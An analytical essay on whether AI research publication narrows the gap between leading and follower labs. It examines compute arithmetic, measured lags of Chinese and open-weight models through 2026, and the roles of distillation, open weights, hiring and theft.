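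Suppose finding serious flaws in software takes 250 units of effective compute. The leader starts with 100 units and the follower with 10, and every year someone publishes a method that triples both. After one year the leader has 300 units and can find the flaws. The follower can find them after three years, with 270 units, but by then the leader has 2,700 and can do things that the follower can't.

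Critics who worry about a rival acquiring that capability are right that publication brought it closer, but the leader is still ahead by ten to one in effective compute, as their opponents say. If the methods appeared every six months instead of every year, the follower would be one year behind the leader instead of two, with the same ratio between them. So publication that speeds up everyone's progress can shorten the lag in time without narrowing the gap in effective compute.

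Both effects appear in the data that Mertens and colleagues collected on models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. Over roughly the same period, the compute used for the highest-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. Publication can explain only part of the reduction, because techniques specific to individual companies contributed about as much to it as techniques the whole field shared.

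Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets the same improvements, then drop that assumption. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Leaders that withhold their methods still get the performance effect, while followers have to wait for leaks or find the methods themselves. In the software example, a follower that received none of the new methods would still have 10 units after three years.

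### Does a shortage of compute make followers more inventive?

A follower might gain more than a leader from the same paper because it needs the paper's ideas more. A company short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leader has more to lose by trying an untested idea in a much larger training run. Epoch AI mentions this possibility and cites DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO as signs of good research judgment.

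It then gives several reasons for doubt. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, which followers lack. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. And scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concedes that some of these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that companies with plenty of compute made them.

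Mertens and colleagues' data give little support to the idea that a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient. They estimated how efficiently each developer turned compute into test scores, compared with a group of small developers. Companies that trained larger models seemed somewhat less efficient, as expected under this idea, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which is short of chips, were the most efficient, at about 60 times the small developers' level. DeepSeek was the least efficient of the ten major developers, at 2.3 times that level.

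DeepSeek's figure may be misleading because the estimates multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters makes it look 18 times less efficient than counting only those it uses for each token. The data also exclude reasoning models such as R1.

Even if a paper helps the follower more, the follower would need to get ten times as much as the leader from each unit of compute to cancel a tenfold gap. Epoch AI thinks original ideas rarely achieve that. It names reasoning models as a possible exception, but OpenAI, itself a leader, invented those.

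### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Followers might catch up for a different reason, which is that each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading model with a "meek" one that always costs $1,000 to train. Both start at $1,000, but the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold every year. Each year, chips also deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and both models benefit. The loss follows a curve like Chinchilla's:

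L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

With a starting budget of 10^20 operations, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending about $336 million on each model.

The meek model keeps up largely because it gets all the new algorithms without having to develop them. If leaders kept these secret and the meek model benefited only from better chips, the leader's advantage after ten years would be 0.49, more than five times as large. The argument for convergence therefore supports the critics on an important point, because convergence is much faster when methods spread to followers, through papers or otherwise.

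The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly approaching the best models' scores on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared small models with the best ones, using the number of parameters as a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Leaders can also release cheap models, so the price comparison is weak evidence about followers.

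*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, limits the claim. It proves that a fixed-budget model eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. On measures without a maximum, the leader often stays ahead or pulls further away.

One set of numbers can show both results. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose the leader always has 90 times the follower's compute, and the follower makes a mistake on 4% of steps and the leader on 2%. Better methods and chips later cut both rates to a tenth, so the difference falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2. But if a long task requires every step to be right, the follower at first has an even chance of completing 17 steps and the leader 34. Later, the follower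 has an even chance of completing 173 and the leader 346, so the leader's advantage grows from 17 steps to 173.

According to Fogelson and colleagues, scale-dependent methods do not prevent followers from eventually converging with leaders on measures that have a maximum. Secrecy doesn't either, as long as some progress is still shared, but it can delay convergence for a long time. A follower that wants a model to do short, routine tasks reliably may therefore need only time and access to published methods. One that wants a model for the longest projects will probably remain behind unless it gets more compute.

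Direct competition is different because a slight advantage can decide who makes the profit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where the advantage is speed. A follower in such a market could read every paper, come close to the leader in capability, and still earn very little.

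## Did the gap grow when Western labs published less?

Western labs published much less about their best models after 2022, which provides a rough natural experiment. If followers depended on new papers, they should have fallen further behind, though with a delay because they could still use the old ones. Their lag has not clearly grown, and most estimates since early 2025 put it between two and eight months. The effect of publication is hard to isolate, however, because chip supply, spending and distillation all changed in the same years.

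### What the labs stopped disclosing

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave test scores but left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Some of the missing information leaked anyway. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts GPT-4's size at 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed.

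OpenAI withheld more with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It didn't explain how it had trained the model and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so rivals had no published method to follow and couldn't train on the full reasoning. But OpenAI said that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Google DeepMind later began delaying some of its papers, and Wan and colleagues rated AI companies less transparent on average in 2025 than in 2024.

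In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that within a couple of years a few American labs would be "way ahead", with unpublished methods worth a tenfold, hundredfold or larger increase in compute. He expected open-weight models to fall behind too. He thought algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a tenfold advantage represents about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. The exception was if the labs "instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", which he thought they probably would unless they improved their security.

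### How quickly rivals reproduced unpublished results

RoseTTAFold shows that an academic team could build a rival to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 from an outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold's developers knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape directly from a set of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a component designed to handle rotations in space. They did not know the detailed architecture, what quantity the training minimized, or DeepMind's training techniques.

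RoseTTAFold followed about seven months later and scored 80.3 out of 100, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2, so it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much. It used about half the training compute, which may explain part of the difference. DeepMind's secrecy therefore preserved some of its advantage for those months, but not most of it.

Rivals reproduced o1 faster. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the preview of o1. Epoch AI gives R1 about 139 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In a separate analysis of the frontier, it gives o1-mini about 137 and the full o1 about 143. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. These intervals start from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished much of the work some time before.

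DeepSeek took about eight months to release a model that used multi-token prediction, which Meta had published in full. Reasoning spread in about half that time, even though its method was secret. One reason is that reasoning promised a much larger improvement. Another is that DeepSeek could add it to V3, which was already trained, whereas multi-token prediction required training a new model. How soon a follower adopts an idea therefore depends on more than whether the idea was published.

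Followers can move this quickly partly because a successful product changes which research seems worth paying for. Suppose an approach would cost $50 million to develop and bring in $200 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance of working expects to earn $20 million and has no reason to try. If a rival then releases a product that works this way, the company might raise its estimate to 60%. It now expects $120 million, so it goes ahead. It can also move researchers off competing approaches. To prevent this, a leader would have to hide the product, or at least what it can do.

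These cases probably make secret methods look easier to reproduce than they are. AlphaFold 2 and o1 are well known because other teams succeeded in imitating them. Outsiders may not know that a lab's secret method exists if nobody else has reproduced it.

### How far behind are followers now?

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026.

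By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although it had not changed and was still the best open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a follower releases something better. It also depends on the starting date. K3.1 Pro was already available through Moonshot's apps when Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described its launch in October. If Raschka had counted from the launch instead of the release of the weights, the lag would have been about 52 days.

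Epoch AI reduces the effect of timing by averaging the lag across every day in a period. It found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, it found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then uses the difference to estimate the model's chance of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing,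 GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A later Chinese model did better on CAISI's tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so open models lagged by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

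Hassabis gave a similar estimate in January 2026, putting Chinese companies about six months behind. This was a well-informed competitor's judgment rather than a measurement.

| Date | Followers | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese models, when one first passed GPT-4 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Artificial Analysis index | 2.3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Artificial Analysis index | 4.3 |
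| 2023–2025 (average) | Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 |
| January 2023–October 2025 (average) | Open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 |
| January 2026 | Chinese companies | Hassabis's estimate | 6 |
| January–May 2026 (average) | Open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US government tests | 6 |
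| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release of weights | Artificial Analysis index | 2.1 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 3.1 |

The longest lag in the table came after GPT-4, the first major model whose design OpenAI kept secret. Secrecy may have contributed, but Chinese companies were also only beginning to build large language models then, and GPT-4 used far more compute than any of them had tried. OpenAI also hid o1's method, yet DeepSeek's lag was only about four months. Two cases with such different results are weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

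The fall from 14 months also exaggerates how much followers gained. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 6 points a year on its index before reasoning models arrived and 14 points a year afterwards. A 14-month lag at the earlier rate and a six-month lag at the later rate both represent a gap of seven points, so the lag could fall from 14 months to six without any change in the capability gap.

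### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, as CAISI acknowledges. The other six months in CAISI's estimate come from tests on which V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5. On a private test that requires models to rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. The two models were close on three sets of competition mathematics problems, where V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%.

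Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and the questions may also end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Familiarity with the questions is not the whole explanation, however, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public collection of hacking challenges, scoring 32% compared with GPT-5.5's 71%.

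Customers may notice weaknesses that public tests miss. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, but that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. Chinese models' lower prices explain part of this difference, but customers evidently still spent more on American models in most kinds of work.

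The estimates also cover different followers. Until late 2024, some of the best open-weight models came from the American company Meta, so open-weight models had a shorter lag than Chinese models. The two groups now overlap much more, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights.

Researchers must also decide when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If it required the open-weight model to score higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. For Chinese models, Epoch AI counted two scores as equal if they were within one point. Late in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3 points and OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, had 146.8. Another half point for Qwen3-Max would have made the scores count as equal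 and cut the lag by two or three months.

Some reports measure the gap in scores instead of months. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). That gap could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast scores were rising.

A model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far from it in another. Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift — it's a Trojan horse* reported that in July 2026 the testing company Arena.ai, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers, placed Kimi K3 first in six of seven categories. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5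 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a test of writing code to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

Followers have nevertheless been catching up on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, a more recent Chinese model, near the top of the four-to-seven-month range. Cyber tests will be a poor guide to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits.

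All these comparisons use models outsiders can test. Leading labs sometimes keep their most capable models private, and a lab may have reached a given score months before releasing a model. The true lag behind the best American models is therefore probably longer than most of the figures in the table.

### Was Aschenbrenner right?

Two and a half years after his forecast, no American lab's public models are years ahead of the best Chinese ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026. By December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

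We can also compare the lag with the advantage he predicted. He thought that better algorithms and more compute contributed about equally to progress. If each triples every year, the leader's effective compute grows roughly tenfold. At that rate, a lag of eight months corresponds to an advantage of about 4.6 times. Even if secret methods caused the whole lag and the shortage of chips caused none of it, that is less than half of the tenfold advantage at the bottom of his range. (He also expected gains from better ways of using models, which would raise the figure somewhat.)

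Evidence from individual models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. If Moonshot's methods had also been ten times less efficient than OpenAI's, K2 Thinking should have been much further behind.

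Labs did diverge, as he predicted, but not always along national lines. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights were released in December 2026. Amazon can buy advanced chips and hire from the leading American labs, yet its model scored lower than K3.1 Pro.

The forecast is hard to refute because it makes an exception for secret methods leaking to China. If they did leak, he expected a short lag, and he could also point to distillation. But the simpler prediction that a few labs would pull far ahead once they stopped publishing was wrong. Followers managed without the papers, whether they stole the missing knowledge, heard it from former employees or worked it out themselves.

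### What else changed in those years

American companies greatly increased their spending advantage. According to Caixin Global, the AI Index put US private AI investment at $285.9 billion. The US government also restricted sales of advanced chips to China from 2022 and later tightened the rules. Both changes should have lengthened the lag, even if Western labs had kept publishing as before. Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

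Distillation worked in the opposite direction. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's weakness at hacking, because Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, which would have left Moonshot with few such answers to train on. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by the export controls. If so, the difference in computing power was smaller than it appeared.

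Chinese labs also kept publishing, so followers could still learn from one another. Moonshot released a technical report with the weights of Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. But it at first published only a launch post for K3.1 Pro, so followers may come to learn less from Chinese labs too.

The lag could have stayed roughly constant because secrecy had little effect, or because distillation and followers' own research offset the effects of secrecy and the chip shortage. The figures fit both explanations, and there is no comparison country that had the same chips and researchers as China but could still read everything Western labs discovered.

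Even a large effect would be hard to see. In the earlier example of the lag formula, doubling the rate at which a follower absorbed the leader's methods shortened its lag by about four months, but the estimates for V4 Pro alone differ by six months depending on who chose the tests. The series can rule out that the retreat from publication quickly put followers years behind on publicly available models, but not that it set them back several months.

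The effect of secrecy may also take longer to appear. DeepSeek built V3 mostly on papers from before 2023, which were already public. As leaders develop more methods without publishing them, those papers will cover less of what a follower needs. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Epoch AI's main reason is China's limited supply of chips, so a wider gap in those years would not show that secrecy had worked.

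## How much did followers learn by other routes?

After Western labs cut back on publishing, followers could still learn through distillation, open weights, staff moves, conversation and theft. This may be one reason they remained only months behind.

### What a follower gets from a model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a commercial model can't see those probabilities, so they train on its written answers instead. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that model-generated text is arguably researchers' most useful day-to-day tool for improving models.

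A teacher's answers can include worked solutions, computer code and examples of using software tools, none of which a paper on training methods would supply in bulk. The leader's computation also goes into producing these answers, which is why Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for companies that can't get enough chips. But a follower doesn't learn from them how the teacher was designed or trained. It can use a published method in every later model, whereas the answers go out of date and it has to collect new ones each time the teacher improves.

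A model can learn much more from another model's answers when they include the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The Llama model first scored below 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3%, while training on full worked reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%. Part of that gain probably came from learning to set out an answer at all. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the model scored 12–16% after training on full reasoning, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

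The student model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but the summaries still helped. Hiding a leading model's reasoning can therefore weaken distillation but not prevent it. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to make distillation less effective.

### How well distillation works

DeepSeek publicly demonstrated distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to imitate R1, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI lists the results on the math benchmarks AIME and MATH and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

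| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model came close to R1, which has about 21 times as many parameters in total. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did badly on the other two tests. GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The scores also reflect what Qwen could already do, and Alibaba had paid for its pre-training.

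Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH scores. Because the results for the two tests differed so much, Epoch doubted that either measured the general benefit of distillation and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, outperformed open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI probably distilled GPT-5-mini from the larger GPT-5, and users comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

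Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this mixed evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it reduced that compute fourfold, a tenfold gap with the leader would effectively shrink to 2.5 to one. Few published methods would save as much. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and leaders could use them too.

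### What Anthropic alleged

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies, through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. MiniMax's exchanges mostly concerned programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's also covered data analysis and interpreting images. DeepSeek asked Claude to reason through problems and to grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within a day.

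None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, but it also had an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argued that distillation had made those controls look less effective than they were.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150–400 billion tokens between them. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion. He still doubted that the data was a crucial factor, because using it well is a research problem and training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse.

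He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On his assumption, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen. The exchanges could have helped with a narrow skill, although grades are usually much shorter than worked solutions.

Anthropic gave much higher numbers seven months later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

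| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | n/a | 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | n/a | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | n/a | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
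| MiniMax | 13 million | n/a | n/a |

At the July rate, DeepSeek would have made 150,000 exchanges about every four hours, so Lambert's February judgment may no longer apply to it. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It also says that Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design.

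Lawfare reported that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba's campaign would turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". This is the free-rider argument again, but the subsidy comes from selling access to a model, so a leader would provide it even if it published nothing.

### Disputed claims about distillation

American security agencies went further than Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies say distillation significantly shortened development and reduced costs, but they don't say by how much.

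Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and well after R1. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report covers only selected cases, but it mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and describes Z.ai trying Fable and giving up.

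Kratsios made the accusation about K3 in July. A Moonshot employee answered sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release and K3's launch (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The short gap doesn't rule out distillation, because companies often use distilled data to fine-tune a model they have already pre-trained. Lambert still thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable had any effect on K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

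China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. That is true of distillation in general. Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate but objects to the lack of permission and the use of false accounts.

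### What would happen if distillation stopped?

A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese labs would not slow down much without distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. American labs pay specialists in mathematics, medicine and other fields to write out solutions. Chinese labs get similar material from American models because it is cheaper and easier, but they could hire their own specialists. Zyphra also distills other companies' models, so the researcher knows the practice well and has a reason to defend it.

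The other argument is that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, where another model's answers are a poor substitute for the model's own attempts. Distilled examples help it get started, but DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without them. Training without them would take more compute, and the follower would still need good training tasks and reliable ways to check answers.

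In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert agrees that distillation mainly helps at the start, especially in a subject where the follower's model is weak. He thinks its importance is declining as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Chinese labs could therefore use one another's open-weight models if they lost access to American ones.

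Other outside assessments also expect limited effects. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that distillation can improve models only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an investor predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. Anthropic, however, says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, though it has not published the figures.

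The timing partly supports the skeptics. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives approximate scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The security agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. However, earlier distillation could have gone unnoticed, and frontier progress sped up after reasoning models arrived.

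A leader could make distillation harder by reserving its best models for selected customers, but it would lose sales.

### Building on open weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of someone else's pre-training and pays only to adapt it. DeepSeek did this with Qwen models and with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which it trained on R1's answers and released alongside R1. ChinaTalk's interviewer said that some companies had copied Llama's architecture, but they could also have learned that from a detailed paper.

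*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. Developers in both countries adopted major open models at similar rates just after release, but use in China kept growing after it had leveled off in the United States. The study also found that the best versions adapted by other developers repeatedly matched or beat official releases of the same size, with the largest improvements among small models.

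These results suggest that open weights help most with small models and applications, and are less useful to a company trying to reach the frontier. DeepSeek did its own pre-training for V3, and Liang thought that Llama was two generations behind in efficiency.

A company can stop writing papers and still release weights, or do the reverse, so a policy on one need not affect the other. According to Epoch AI, Meta has been moving away from open releases, though Meta says it will eventually offer open versions of its next models. If every American company stopped releasing weights, Chinese developers could still start from Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

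### Staff moves and conversation

Someone who has worked at a leading lab knows which experiments failed and which details the papers left out. A former DeepSeek employee could have saved researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua much of the work when they tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results.

The size of this effect is unknown, and it doesn't always favor the follower. Epoch AI observes that researchers move from leaders to smaller companies, such as from OpenAI to France's Mistral, but also in the other direction. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Most of the leading labs are in the San Francisco area, so casual conversation probably helps other companies there more than companies in China. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, which suggests that a Chinese lab can do well without hiring from American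 ones.

Secrecy could make hiring a more important route. Once a company publishes a method, rivals no longer need to hire someone to explain the basic idea, though they may still want help applying it. If the company keeps the method secret, an employee who knows it becomes more valuable to rivals.

### Theft

Thieves can obtain code, chip designs or the weights of an unreleased model. In the clearest proven case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding is the employee in the indictment that Aschenbrenner cites. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together, engineering of a kind that companies rarely publish. The conviction does not show that the theft improved any Chinese model.

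Broader claims about theft are harder to apply to AI. Stein's article for CEPA cites a 2017 estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The estimate covers every industry, and Stein acknowledges that such figures may be exaggerated. American officials also describe distillation as theft. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called Moonshot's alleged campaign "a heist", while AI experts quoted by Shen replied that copyright does not cover a model's answers. Counting the same exchanges as both distillation and theft would overstate how much followers gained.

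A leader that publishes less has more secrets to steal. It gains a lasting advantage only if it can also protect them.

### Why the shares don't add up

The distilled Qwen models show how hard it is to divide the credit among the routes. DeepSeek made them by training Alibaba's weights on R1's answers, and it had built R1 with reinforcement learning methods that began with OpenAI's published work. If any one of these had been missing, the models would have been worse or would not have existed.

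Suppose a follower's model would score 30 on a test with no outside help, 35 with a leader's papers, 40 with answers from the leader's model, and 60 with both. Together, the papers and answers add 30 points. Taking away the papers would lower the score by 20 points, or two-thirds of the gain, and taking away the answers would lower it by 25, or five-sixths. Critics of publication could correctly cite the first figure, and critics of distillation the second. The two losses add up to more than the total gain because the papers help the follower use the answers.

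Routes can also replace one another. If a follower could learn a method from either a paper or a former employee, closing one route would make little difference, and the follower would miss out on the method only if both closed. Studying the effect of removing one route at a time might then make both look unimportant.

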